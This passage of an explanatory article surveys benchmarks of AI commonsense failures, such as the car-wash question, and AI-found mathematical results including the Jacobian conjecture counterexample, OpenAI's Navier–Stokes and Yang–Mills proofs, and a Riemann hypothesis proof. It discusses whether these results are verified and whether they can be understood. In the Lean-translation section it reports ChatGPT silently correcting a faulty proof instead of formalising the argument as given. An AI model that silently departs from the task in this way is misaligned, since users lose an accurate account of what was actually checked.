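To see how common such failures are, the team wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 everyday questions, and gave it to 14 models. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden requirement, average accuracy was 84.2%, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Questions where an object has to be present, as at the car wash, were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models, with an average of 61.5%. On the other types, such as questions where a shop is closed or does not offer the service, the averages were between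 82% and 93%. In 19 scenarios, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading cue became weaker.

### Removing the requirement

A model can answer "drive" because it realises that the car has to be there, or because it prefers driving. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card separates the two. Li and colleagues built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 such pairs. A small edit removes the requirement, for example by replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. They kept a pair only if at least four of five people agreed on the right answer to each version. For each model they calculated

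selectivity = P(demanding option, if required) − P(demanding option, if not required),

where the demanding option is the one that meets the requirement, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" scores 100% on the usual kind of test but has a selectivity of zero. The table gives percentages for some of the ten models, with differences calculated from unrounded figures.

| Solver | Demanding option when required | Demanding option when not required | Selectivity |
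|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 | 19 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| People | 96 | 10 | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it acted on requirements that did not apply almost twice as often as people did. Its perfect score in the first column therefore overstates how well it weighs the requirement. The figures for people make them look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the team used the same ratings to choose the questions.

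### Which failures persist in newer models

The car-wash failure persists in some recent models. In CORE-100, which used versions available in July 2026, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its answers to questions where an object had to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. By 2024, however, changing the numbers in a problem barely lowered the strongest models' scores. It is less clear how current models would do on problems like those in MATH-Perturb, since the drops above come from models released by early 2025.

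*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also found progress, on 100 questions designed to trigger a wrong first reaction. GPT-4o got 39.7% right, GPT-5.4 got 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got 80.3%. Extended thinking added only about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude. All eight models failed three of the questions every time, but Tang did not formally test people, so some of the failures may be due to the questions rather than the models.

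A different prompt can remove the car-wash error. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in all 100 attempts with a short prompt that made it reason in a fixed structure. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it said "drive" in none of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with another. All 100 answers to the short prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model evidently knew this. But the test did not include an errand that can be done on foot. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models with both kinds of question, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 4 points. Another prompt told models to imagine that the most obvious object or place was missing. With it, DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed when the requirement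 applied, but R1 chose the demanding option 31 points more often when the requirement did not apply.

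## New mathematical results found by methods that are unclear

Altering a question helps when nobody can check a model's next answer directly, but in research mathematics people often can, however the model found it. In December 2025 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve many kinds of complex problem by somewhat ad hoc means. He thought this was becoming a reality, though he doubted that current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence. The means may be random, reliant on brute force, ungrounded or fallible, and they may either be impossible to interpret or come from similar tricks in the training data.

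Tao wrote that AI tools succeed at more and more tasks, particularly when strict verification filters out the wrong attempts. Greenblatt's search for grid-puzzle programs used the example grids as such a filter. Tao compared the tools' results to a magic trick, which may impress people less once they know how it works. He thinks cleverness and intelligence are much less closely linked in AI tools than in people.

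### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y).

If the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from a map's derivatives, isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places and can be undone there. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be undone as a whole by another polynomial map. The Jacobian conjecture is that it can. This is easy to prove with one variable, because only straight-line formulas such as 2x + 3 have a constant derivative. It is far from obvious with more variables, because a map that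 can be undone near every point may still send distant points to the same place. A ribbon wound three times round a drum is similar, because no two points on a short piece lie over the same spot on the drum, but three points of the whole ribbon do.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X and credited the company's model Claude Fable 5. Tao wrote it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. With the variables renamed, the map turns (x, y, z) into (P, Q, R), where

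P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for instance, R is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A map that sends three inputs to the same output has no inverse, so the conjecture is false for three variables, and therefore for any larger number, but it remains open for two.

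Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check this counterexample without knowing anything about Fable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that someone had checked it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it independently with Isabelle, another proof-checking program.

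### Could brute force have found it?

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the result had not changed his view of what AI can do and that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. In context, the quoted remark seems to mean that a single example teaches mathematicians less than a proof would. He added that there are a lot of polynomials and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines, which suggests he thinks Fable found the map by searching.

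Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force could find such a map. Its polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. Every term except the constant has to cancel, which gives 1,329 conditions by Tao's formula (his post says 1,299, apparently a slip). He compared this with the 120 coefficients of a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables. The map consists of three polynomials, so there are really 360 coefficients to choose, still far fewer than the number of conditions. Even if each coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps, too many for any machine to try, and Alpöge's would not be among them, since it has coefficients as large as 12.

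This rules out a blind search but not a narrower one. Alpöge's map has a symmetry: if you multiply x by any nonzero number t, divide y by t and divide z by t², the outputs become P/t², Q/t and tR. A search limited to maps of degree seven with this symmetry is far smaller, with 26 coefficients to choose and at most 36 conditions to meet. However, a solver would first need a reason to try this symmetry among many others.

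So Blumberg and Tao may disagree less than it seems. In *Brute intelligence*, the blogger benn compares their views and suggests a middle possibility, in which a model makes educated guesses, tests them, learns from the failures and tries again, much faster than people could. He describes how the mathematician Dmitry Rybin used ChatGPT to disprove another conjecture. Rybin opened with the instruction "You should do a breakthrough" and then sent three more messages telling the model to continue and to have a clear strategy. Those three messages contained no mathematics, so at least in that case the idea did not come from his prompts.

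If Fable worked in this way, the counterexample is evidence that it can choose promising families of maps and test them. That is a greater ability than Blumberg's remark about checking them all suggests, but Fable could have it without a general understanding of why such maps exist.

### Attempts to reconstruct the route

Fable's method for finding the map is not publicly known. Alpöge did not respond to Fortune's request for comment for Roytburg's article, and no chain of thought has been published. Van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the counterexample. He set out to show how someone could have found it without AI.

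He started with x + x²y + x³z as one of the three formulas. It factors into x(1 + xy + x²z), which matters because a formula that factors can't belong to a map that another polynomial map undoes. (Substituting the inverse map into the formula would have to give a single variable, and a single variable does not factor.) Any map that contains this formula and has a constant, non-zero determinant is therefore a counterexample. He then assumed that z appears only to the first power in the other two formulas. This makes the determinant a quadratic in z, so he needed the z² and z terms to vanish and the rest to be constant. At each step he made the simplest choice he could. In the end a single unknown number λ remained, with

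9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0,

which gives λ = −2/3. The resulting map is Alpöge's with the variables and outputs rescaled.

The derivation uses only elementary mathematics, but van den Essen already knew the answer. He chose his first formula after looking at Alpöge's R, which factors in the same way, into x(2 − 3xy − x²z). Several of his "simplest" choices would have been harder to make without knowing that they would work. He showed that a short derivation of the map exists, but not that Fable found the map that way.

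In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, an amateur, SonOfLilit, tried to reconstruct the model's own reasoning. He or she showed one copy of Fable the counterexample and asked it to write hints that did not reveal it, then had a second copy follow them. If the second copy got lost, the first revised the hints. The successful hints included looking in three dimensions instead of two, and looking for a map that sends three points, instead of two, to the same point. These hints also came from a model that had been shown the answer, so they are no better evidence of how the counterexample was originally found than van den Essen's derivation.

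Anthropic published more detail about an August 2026 result on the Riemann zeta function. An unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in two sessions, using 31 million tokens, after an employee who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. These details show how little mathematical help the model had and how much computing it needed. An appendix contains Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the result, but this is weaker evidence, since models often misdescribe their methods. A count of failed attempts would also be useful, because a success rate of one in two implies a very different chance of solving the next problem than a rate of one in ten thousand.

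### An explanation found afterwards

Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". In this case, an explanation followed within days. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits a geometric interpretation of the map to Andy Jiang, who also found it using AI and posted it one day after the announcement.

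Tao's version of the explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. This multiplication map sends three different pairs to the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors can serve as the linear one. But the map can be undone locally as long as the linear factor doesn't share a root with the quadratic one. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, so someone who knows that the linear factor was close to t − 1 can tell which root now belongs to it.

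A map that can be undone near every point but sends three inputs to one output has the properties a counterexample needs. But these polynomials have five coefficients between them and must satisfy extra conditions, whereas the conjecture is about maps on ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that for one choice of conditions, three freely chosen numbers can describe the allowed pairs. He calls this step a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* offers a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates.

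Other mathematicians soon built on the example. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples one day after Alpöge's announcement. Gao, who credits Fable with helping in the proofs, constructed new kinds of counterexample in higher dimensions, where a typical output can come from as many inputs as one likes. De Bondt (2026), in *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, then constructed a much simpler type of counterexample, a map of degree three in 90 dimensions. None of them needed to know how Fable had found the first map, because they could work from its three lines of algebra.

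### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

A long proof is harder to learn from. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them can break down. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize for a solution. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean.

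NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent. This would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI had also set its model to work on all the other open Millennium problems and a few more, so the proof it announced came from a larger set of attempts.

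Mathematicians were already getting close to a solution. Martin Hairer of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on it with Alpöge and several AI tools, believes that OpenAI or its agents knew about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Whether the model had their approach matters a lot for judging its ability, because completing a known approach is easier than finding one, but it doesn't matter for judging the theorem.

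The mathematicians NPR interviewed mostly believed the proof, because the Lean version had passed the computer's check. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the 166-page written version does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. He said it "doesn't teach us much" in its present form, but could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

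### What the Lean check covers

The computer's check applies only to the Lean code. In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's code does not match its written proof. They begin with a small example of how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT silently used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so its Lean proof was valid but did not confirm the original argument.

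They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure than the paper does, using a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They want mathematicians to review the paper as they would any other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code still establishes the theorem, but it does not verify the proof that people can read. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program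 can translate every mathematical text faithfully into Lean, but this does not rule out comparing one paper with its code.

In a 79-page paper published on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. However, by late November nobody outside the team had reported checking it, and the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

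### Proofs that nobody can yet explain

OpenAI also announced a partial solution to a Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof shows that the theory is mathematically sound but does not address the second half of the problem, the "mass gap". On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. The physicists also had a 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published and which they said they did "not claim to fully understand".

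On the same day as the new Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A group of independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and reported that every step was valid. Maynard said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. Outsiders still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had reported doing so by late November.

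Alpöge chose the approach but does not yet fully understand key steps that Claude supplied. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, arguing that he had found the proof and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari also wrote that having a proof and understanding it are now clearly different things. In the past, mathematicians usually had to understand a proof before they could check it, so they rarely had to separate the two.

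### What still depends on the method

The method hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true, as long as the result can be reliably checked. The Jacobian conjecture would be just as false if Fable had found its map by guessing at random. In that case, the only drawback of a crude method is the computing time it uses, because the check rejects its failed attempts.

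The method also matters when people use such a success to predict further successes. According to Mint, the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. He thinks the mass gap problem has no comparable earlier work to build on, and guesses that a solution is far off. Because the model could draw on Balaban's work, its success is good evidence that it can complete a long and complicated research programme, but much weaker evidence that it can start one.

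Forecasts of this kind have often been too cautious, though. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Understanding AI points out that the proof could be a sign of very general ability, or of ability that does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The proof would be equally valid in both cases, so its validity doesn't show which is true.

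A method that produces thousands of wrong attempts needs a way to reject them. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A model that succeeds in mathematics by guessing and checking might therefore do much worse in those fields, while one that rarely makes a wrong step would be less affected.

Mathematicians also can't learn what to do with a result just by checking it. Maynard said that mathematicians, few of whom doubted the Riemann hypothesis, had wanted to know why it was true. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarises a talk in July 2026 in which Tao made a similar point. He said that mathematicians used to treat results as enough on their own, until people found a way "to automate outcomes without process". He argued that a result has to be explained,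 accepted and finally put into textbooks before engineers and physicists can make much use of it. AI depends on those textbooks too, and Tao attributes much of its success in mathematics to the definitions and theories that people have spent centuries organising.
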